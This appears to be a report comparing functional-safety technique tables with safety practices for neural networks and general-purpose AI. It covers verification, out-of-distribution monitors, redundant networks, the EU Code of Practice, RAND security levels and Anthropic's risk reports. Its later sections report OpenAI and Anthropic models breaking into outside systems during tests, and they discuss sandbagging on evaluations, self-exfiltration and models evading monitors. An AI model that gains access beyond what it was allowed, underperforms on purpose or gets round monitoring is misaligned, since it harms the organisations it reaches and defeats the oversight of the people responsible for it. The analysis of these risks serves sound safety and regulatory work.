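#### Proofs about small changes and proofs about rules

Most proofs for image networks cover only inputs close to one test image, the same limit as AIST's maximum safe radius. They also cover a narrow range of conditions. MetaRoom comes closest to a physical hazard, since it concerns a robot's camera moving along its axis or turning, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A warehouse truck's own vibration moves its camera further than that.

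Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for the purpose, but accuracy suffers. Ladner and colleagues report the following for networks trained this way, where certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also finds a proof:

| Images and size of change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 84% to 85% | 60% to 66% |
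| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% to 58% | 35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41% to 42% | 28% |

At 8/255, the top network on RobustBench keeps 94% ordinary accuracy but has no proof of robustness. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but a guarantee at this level currently lowers ordinary accuracy by over 35 points. Verification is also slow. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases.

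The five inputs in the ACAS Xu benchmark describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write rules for whole regions of the input space, and a proof then covers every situation in the region. Another benchmark, on neural networks that certify the safety of a controller, requires proofs over a system's entire range of states. The winning verifier settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. Such rules are the partial specifications that Salay and Czarnecki wanted in 2018, and verifiers can now check them in minutes for networks of this kind. Such a proof does not affect accuracy, and it covers exactly the failures that the rule describes.

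#### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

A verifier is a program and can give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. An assessor could reasonably ask for the same result from two unrelated tools. It would be better still to have a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which the organisers want every tool to produce eventually.

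Rounding can change whether a test case violates a condition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a condition on one computer but satisfied it on another. Verifiers generally model networks in exact arithmetic, while the chip in a truck rounds every result. Developers should therefore leave a margin in the condition and repeat the test cases on the chip they install, as ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA already expect for converted networks.

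### Out-of-distribution monitors

These proofs don't help when the camera shows something the developers never considered. A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs is meant to detect such situations by calculating a score for each input and comparing it with a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest class probability. With a threshold of 0.80, an image that gets 0.97 for "person" passes, but one whose highest probability is 0.55 raises an alarm, and the truck slows down. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also slows the truck more often for ordinary ones.

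Researchers usually summarise this trade-off in one number, FPR95, which has two definitions. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), it is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the monitor detects 95% of the anomalies. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. Under both definitions, a perfect monitor has an FPR95 of 0% and one no better than chance has about 95%, so the figures below show how well a score separates the two groups. A developer who needs the false alarm rate must check which definition a paper uses.

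#### Near and far shifts

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains the usual distinction. A near shift brings in new classes that resemble the old ones, and a far shift brings in quite different content. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, other small photographs of objects are near, while handwritten digits and pictures of places are far. *RankOOD* (2025) gives FPR95 for many scores, of which these are four:

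| Score | Near shifts, average | Far shifts, average | Handwritten digits | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 44% | 30% | 23% | 39% |
| Highest class probability | 48% | 32% | 24% | 42% |
| ODIN | 76% | 58% | 24% | 70% |
| MDSEns | 92% | 61% | 1% | 94% |

Results on one kind of shift don't carry over to another. A developer who tested only on digits would choose MDSEns, which is nearly perfect on digits but useless on places. The simplest score beats two more elaborate ones.

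Large modern networks do better on far shifts but not on near ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 scores on eight networks with difficult images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. The lowest FPR95 for any combination was 64%. One network averaged 21% on other test sets and 65% on this one. Some of the "unfamiliar" images in older test sets actually show familiar things. When researchers removed such images from 11 sets, the average fell from 23% to 12%, so monitors may be better at detecting clearly unfamiliar images than older results suggest.

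Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones can be dangerous. In an almond-inspection task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), the best monitor in the study had an FPR95 of 93% for rye flakes and 79% for blanched peanuts, which could harm someone with an allergy. For one class of glass shards it was 32%, because the shards resemble pieces of almond shell. *ICONIC-444* warns against relying on AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random ordinary one. A monitor can exceed 90% on that measure and still raise far too many false alarms at the threshold a safety function needs.

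#### What false alarms cost

If the truck's monitor passes 95% of ordinary images and checks ten images a second, it rejects 1,800 ordinary images an hour. Successive images look alike, so the false alarms would come in runs, but the truck would still spend about three minutes of every hour responding to them. A warehouse operator may accept that. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway creates a new hazard, so its developers would have to set a much more tolerant threshold, and the monitor would then catch fewer unfamiliar scenes than the published figures suggest.

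A monitor can also miss the network's errors because it checks for unusual inputs, not wrong outputs. If the network misses a half-hidden person in an ordinary aisle, the image may still closely resemble the training data. However, the monitor doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, and a simple monitor can work well where the inputs are simple. For the battery gauge, a few lines of conventional code can check whether the voltage, current and temperature are within the range of the training data.

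### Redundant networks that fail together

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists many ways to make redundant networks different but gives no way to predict whether they will fail on different inputs. A well-known experiment with conventional software, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, gives reason to doubt that they will. In it, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without talking to each other. Of the 24 versions that failed on some inputs, several failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

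A committee would most like to know how often two separately trained pedestrian detectors miss the same person, but figures are hard to find. The nearest recent measurements concern programs written by language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent, and the result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. In a third, nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. The reasons the paper gives for shared failures, such as overlapping public training data and shared base models, apply just as well to networks that process images, though the size of the effect may be quite different.

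Adding more models to a majority vote doesn't necessarily help. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites research in which the benefit of majority voting levelled off because the models shared errors, and a case in which voting amplified a misconception that most of the models had.

#### A worked example

Three networks watch for people in front of the truck, and each misses 1% of them. If the misses are independent, at least two of the three miss the same person with probability

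3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Now suppose that one person in 500 is so hard to see that all three networks miss them. These people account for a fifth of each network's misses, and the other four fifths remain independent.

| | One network misses | At least two of three miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| One fifth of misses shared | 1% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

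If the truck stops when two networks see a person, it misses seven times as many people as it would if the networks' misses were independent. Stopping when any one network sees a person hardly helps, because all the networks miss some of the same people. The truck then misses 2,000 times as many people as it would with independent misses. This rule also causes nearly three times as many false alarms as a single network, if false alarms are independent and rare.

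*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the expected gain that voting delivers. In the example, voting cuts the miss rate by 0.78 points instead of 0.97, so its effectiveness is 80%. But a safety analysis depends on the misses that remain, and even at 80% effectiveness there are seven times as many as expected. Developers should therefore report the joint miss rate itself.

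Detecting shared failures takes much less testing than proving that the joint failure rate is very low. In a test with 10,000 different people, two networks would both miss about one person if their failures were independent, and about 21 with the shared misses in the example. A committee could require this count whenever a developer claims credit for redundancy. Researchers have found that voting can help even when failures are correlated, and in the example it still removes more than three quarters of the misses. Voting mainly requires extra computing and training data, and it addresses any kind of miss that the networks don't share, including misses nobody foresaw.

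### Could one grade fit every use?

Suppose a committee had to fill in the SIL 2 column of a technique table for three products that happen to need SIL 2. On the evidence so far, reasonable grades would be:

| Technique | Battery gauge with three readings | Truck in a locked warehouse | Car on public roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | – | R |
| Formal verification | HR | – | – |
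| Out-of-distribution monitor | HR, as a range check | R | – |
| Redundant networks with a measured joint miss rate | R | HR | HR |

These grades are judgements, and others would fill in some cells differently. For example, a carmaker whose vehicle can slow down gently might well use a monitor. But no row has the same grade throughout, even though the SIL doesn't change, because the applications differ in the kind of input, whether anyone has a reason to attack, and whether stopping is safe. A single column would have to average over these differences. If a committee gave adversarial training HR at SIL 2 because of road signs, the warehouse developer would have to accept a less accurate network or explain to an assessor why it hadn't used the technique.

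Adding the conditions to the row would solve much of this. A row could read "adversarial training, where people outside the developer's control can alter what the sensor sees", and its grade would apply only in that case. The "required" prompts in UL 4600 already work in a similar way.

There is still a good case for listing these techniques, imperfect as they are. No technique listed in IEC 61508 removes every fault. Design reviews and boundary tests both miss faults, and developers use them together because each finds some that the other misses. If the truck's network would miss ten people a year in unfamiliar scenes, a monitor that detects half of those scenes might prevent five of the misses, even if no one can prove a failure rate. If the standard didn't list the monitor, some developers would never consider it. Listing a technique also lets a committee prescribe a test for it, which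 matters because developers could claim almost any level of robustness before researchers agreed on standard attacks.

This argument is weak because a design review rarely makes a program worse, whereas adversarial training can make a network miss more people, and an overly sensitive input monitor can make a car brake unnecessarily on a motorway. A developer could apply every listed technique and end up with a less safe product. The evidence supports a grade no higher than R for techniques with such side effects, and the row for each should require developers to measure the network with and without the technique on the hazards of their own product.

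## Recommended-practice lists for general-purpose AI

A committee must know roughly how developers will use a component before it can attach a condition to a grade, such as "where people outside the developer's control can alter what the sensor sees". General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed use. The same model may help a student with chemistry, write billing software and operate part of a company's network.

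Analysts set a safety integrity level (SIL) for a single safety function, whose failure has consequences they can work out. They cannot do this for a general-purpose model as a whole. Companies and governments have still written lists of recommended practices for these models, with levels based mostly on what a model can do or who might attack it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter describes one way to fulfil the extra duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,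 treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

The wording discussed here comes from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures.

| Commitment | What a company that signs must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Describe how it manages risk, and review this at least once a year |
| 2 and 3. Identify and analyse risks | Examine four named risks and any others it finds, test the model, and estimate probability and severity |
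| 4. Decide on acceptance | Define risk tiers, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Reduce the risk from the model's behaviour and from people who misuse it |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model's parameters from theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model report | Justify its decision to the EU's AI Office |
| 8. Responsibilities | Name who oversees, manages, monitors and audits the risk |
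| 9. Serious incidents | Report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records for ten years, and publish summaries where necessary |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

A company completes the full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It repeats the assessment if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or an increase in the model's abilities. In between, it runs quicker tests at points it chose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. It also updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

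The tiers resemble integrity levels, except that each company defines its own. For each named risk, the tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the company's model has reached. The company then outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. Two companies could therefore put the same ability in different tiers and attach different safeguards to it. By contrast, IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer argue about which SIL a function needs, but not redefine the SILs.

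#### The mitigations and evaluations it names

Commitment 5 gives eight examples of safety mitigations. They include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted users. One example, techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, is still largely a research aim for models of this size. Like Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800, the list includes both routine practice and research aims without grading them. The company chooses its own mitigations, but they must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them.

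The chapter's examples of evaluations range from question sets to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. The chapter sets much stricter requirements for how companies carry out the tests than for which tests they choose. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with skill matching that of the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter gives 20 working days as long enough for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched for such evaluators and found none.

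Companies must also test their safeguards, and the more a company relies on them in deciding to accept the risk, the more thorough the tests must be. This rule is sensible, but a company that accepts the risk because its model is too weak to do much harm needs little evidence about its safeguards. When a later model is strong enough to do much harm, the company will need that evidence at once.

### Replacing a listed security measure

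The security list in Appendix 4 looks more like a technique table because it pairs 25 objectives with measures for achieving them. For instance, a company adopts a policy on removable media to reduce the risk of malware from portable devices. It controls access to every device that stores a model's parameters and sets up alerts to prevent unauthorised copying of them.

Under Measure 6.2, companies that deviate from a listed measure must use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". Measure 7.3 requires them to justify the alternative in the model report. For example, a company that blocks the ports on all its computers could omit the policy on removable media, because nobody could connect a device.

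| | IEC 61508, highly recommended technique | EU Code, listed security measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer leave it out? | Yes, with an explanation | Only by replacing it |
| What must a replacement achieve? | The properties in Annex C, which are guidance | The listed objective, which is binding on companies that sign |
| Who judges the reasons? | The assessor | The AI Office |
| Is there a scale for the strength of the reasons? | R1 to R3 | No |

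The Code's rule is stricter as written, because a company can't satisfy it just by justifying why it did nothing. The Code also avoids a weakness of the IEC 61508 tables by stating the purpose of each measure next to the measure. But five of the 25 measures contain the words "as appropriate", including those on encryption, confidential computing (which protects data while a chip is processing it) and outside security reviews. A company that considers confidential computing inappropriate for its systems can argue that it has not deviated from the list and so owes no justification. It would still have to meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access while the model is running.

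The list has no columns for different levels of risk. Companies may phase in the measures as their models become more capable, and the commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. That exemption makes sense because a thief would gain nothing from stealing such a model.

The chapter should stay current longer than the IEC 61508 tables because it often calls for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" without naming them. Its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so companies have to keep improving even if nobody edits the text. However, a company and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is. The experts who chaired the drafting also wanted a review about every two years.

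### Enforcement in 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

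Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, concludes that the office expects them to have signed the Code by now or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The second option in effect lets companies substitute other measures for the whole Code.

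The AI Office has a role like that of an IEC 61508 assessor, but few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, the chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies. If each has one leading model and updates its report every six months, the office receives 10 to 30 reports a year, each containing an argument that someone has to check.

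Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics have complained about both the pace and the resources. One complaint concerned an incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while being tested. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Commitment 9 gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission could not penalise anyone until August.

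The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. The Commission published it 15 months after the Code, and it is the kind of guidance that Ladkin found missing between editions of IEC 61508.

### RAND's security levels

The Code names one outside guide to security, a report by the American research organisation RAND called *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that a company should be able to keep out:

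| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

Each level adds its own list of measures to those for the levels below. RAND's advice includes keeping copies of the parameters on a few controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them. RAND judged that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of further investment.

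RAND's list is the closest of the general-purpose AI lists to an IEC 61508 table, because a reader can look up a level and find what to do. Its security levels (SLs) are defined by the budget of the attacker they should stop, rather than by a target failure rate as SILs are. RAND used published research and expert interviews to decide which measures would stop which attackers, and nobody has measured how often criminal groups steal model parameters from companies at SL3.

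Attackers also become more capable over time. The Code requires companies to defend at least against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. RAND describes its SL3 attacker in almost the same terms, with the budget in dollars. As AI tools do more of the work of finding software weaknesses, the same budget will buy a stronger attack. A company could therefore follow the SL3 list exactly, change nothing, and drop below SL3 within a few years. A relay that met SIL 3 for heat and wear does not have this problem, because those hazards do not become more capable over time.

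The Code does not require any of RAND's levels. Companies describe how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's, and they could reasonably use the SL3 list to check the 25 measures in Appendix 4.

### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Several developers had their own safety frameworks before the Code required one. In such a framework, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, decides how to test for it, and commits to certain safeguards for any model that has it. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. Such a comparison can show that a measure is feasible, but not how much risk it removes.

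In such a framework, safeguards depend on the threshold, so a mistake about the threshold undermines them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold, for example, for AI that automates AI research, which could speed up development beyond what people can oversee. Anthropic defines this threshold itself, and must also stay below it or add safeguards on reaching it. It updated the threshold before its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August.

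Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from automated research as low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR saw extensive internal data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. This time it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

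*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, suggests that two groups of experts with access to much the same data disagreed about a threshold partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. Once a model passes nearly every task, the tests can no longer show how far past the threshold it is, so people have to judge. Assigning a SIL also takes judgement, but the harm from an exploding boiler stays the same whatever the control system, while a model's abilities change with every release and the tests for them have to be replaced almost as often.

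### METR's October review and the effect of safeguards

METR had reviewed another part of the same report on 20 October. That part covered misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's assurance argument consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The next three concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm could follow. Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards such as monitoring and restricted test environments. Anthropic considers it "likely" that these would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were unknown and affected everything the model did. The last two cover the completeness of the analysis and the possibility that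 somebody has deliberately misaligned a model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

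The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An assessor under IEC 61508 would also expect to see the underlying records.

A made-up calculation shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model is able to cause it (1 chance in 1,000), the model is inclined to (1 in 10), and the safeguards fail to stop it (1 in 10). The company multiplies these to get a risk of 1 in 100,000. A reviewer who is convinced only by the first figure can conclude only that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If the company then releases a model that is certainly able to cause the catastrophe, the risk by the company's figures is 1 in 100, but the reviewer has no upper limit because the other two figures were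 never convincing.

The multiplication also assumes that the three are independent. This is doubtful, as it is for redundant networks that miss the same pedestrian, because a more capable model may also be better at getting around the safeguards.

Anthropic has disclosed cases where a safeguard existed but did not have the expected effect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, and raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those eleven months, anyone filling in a technique table would have marked the classifier as present.

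The second case involves isolation, which the Code lists as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of a company's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of records that included the fourth, which turned up in August when staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

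Instead of only recording whether the test environment is isolated, it would be better for a table to require the developer to try to reach the internet from inside it before each series of tests and record the result. This takes minutes. To test monitoring, staff could insert known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 300 independent examples, the 3/p rule supports a miss rate below 1% for behaviour of that kind. The result would not support any figure for behaviour that the staff had not thought of, or for a model that can tell the examples from real cases.

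### Would graded lists help?

Advocates of safety engineering in this field can point to how poor the present measurements are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and 81% cover only risks already identified and understood. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues want developers to estimate probability and severity, as engineers do for functional safety, and cite the SILs as a model.

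One of their proposals takes account of how often people make a given kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests in real use

Their example uses a public collection of conversations and refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model. I recalculated the last column from the formula.

| Kind of request | Refused | Share of requests | Answered, per 100,000 requests of all kinds |
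|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper prints about 1,150 and 120 for the last two rows, which do not follow from its formula.) The model answers about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm, although the refusal rates look similar. This comparison is useful for common harms but much less useful for a biological weapon, where one answer to the wrong person may matter more than everything else in the table.

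Yu and colleagues describe a SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure, but this description omits the techniques that go with each level. Better probability estimates would help with frequent, moderate harms. For rare catastrophes, as for software at the higher SILs, developers would still have to rely on lists of techniques and ask what each one achieves.

Deliberate misuse makes a numerical target even harder to interpret. A safeguard that wrongly allows one dangerous request in 10,000 would just meet the upper limit for SIL 4 if it were an ordinary shutdown function. But by the 3/p rule, an attacker who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts and the attacker cannot get another, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The appropriate grade for the same safeguard could therefore vary widely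 depending on the other controls around it.

Some safety engineers reject levels for the whole model. Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that assessing the safety of general-purpose models is intractable unless developers define where and how people will use them, because there are too many applications. Khlaaf wanted developers to define an operational design domain first, as carmakers do. This would work for a hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes, but it would not cover the risks named in the Code, most of which involve people using a model in ways its developer never intended.

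Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects instead that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks that talk of auditing and verification has got ahead of the science, and that nobody can build safety standards on judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. A grade would make this worse if it made such a judgement look like a measurement.

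I find this convincing for alignment training and for most of the safety mitigations in Commitment 5, but not for security. Background checks, encryption and access controls are older than AI, auditors know how to check them, and RAND has already sorted them by the type of attacker they defend against. The AI Office could use RAND's lists to set a minimum for each tier that companies now define for themselves. It could also require the simple checks on isolation and monitoring at every tier, since their value does not depend on how capable the model is.
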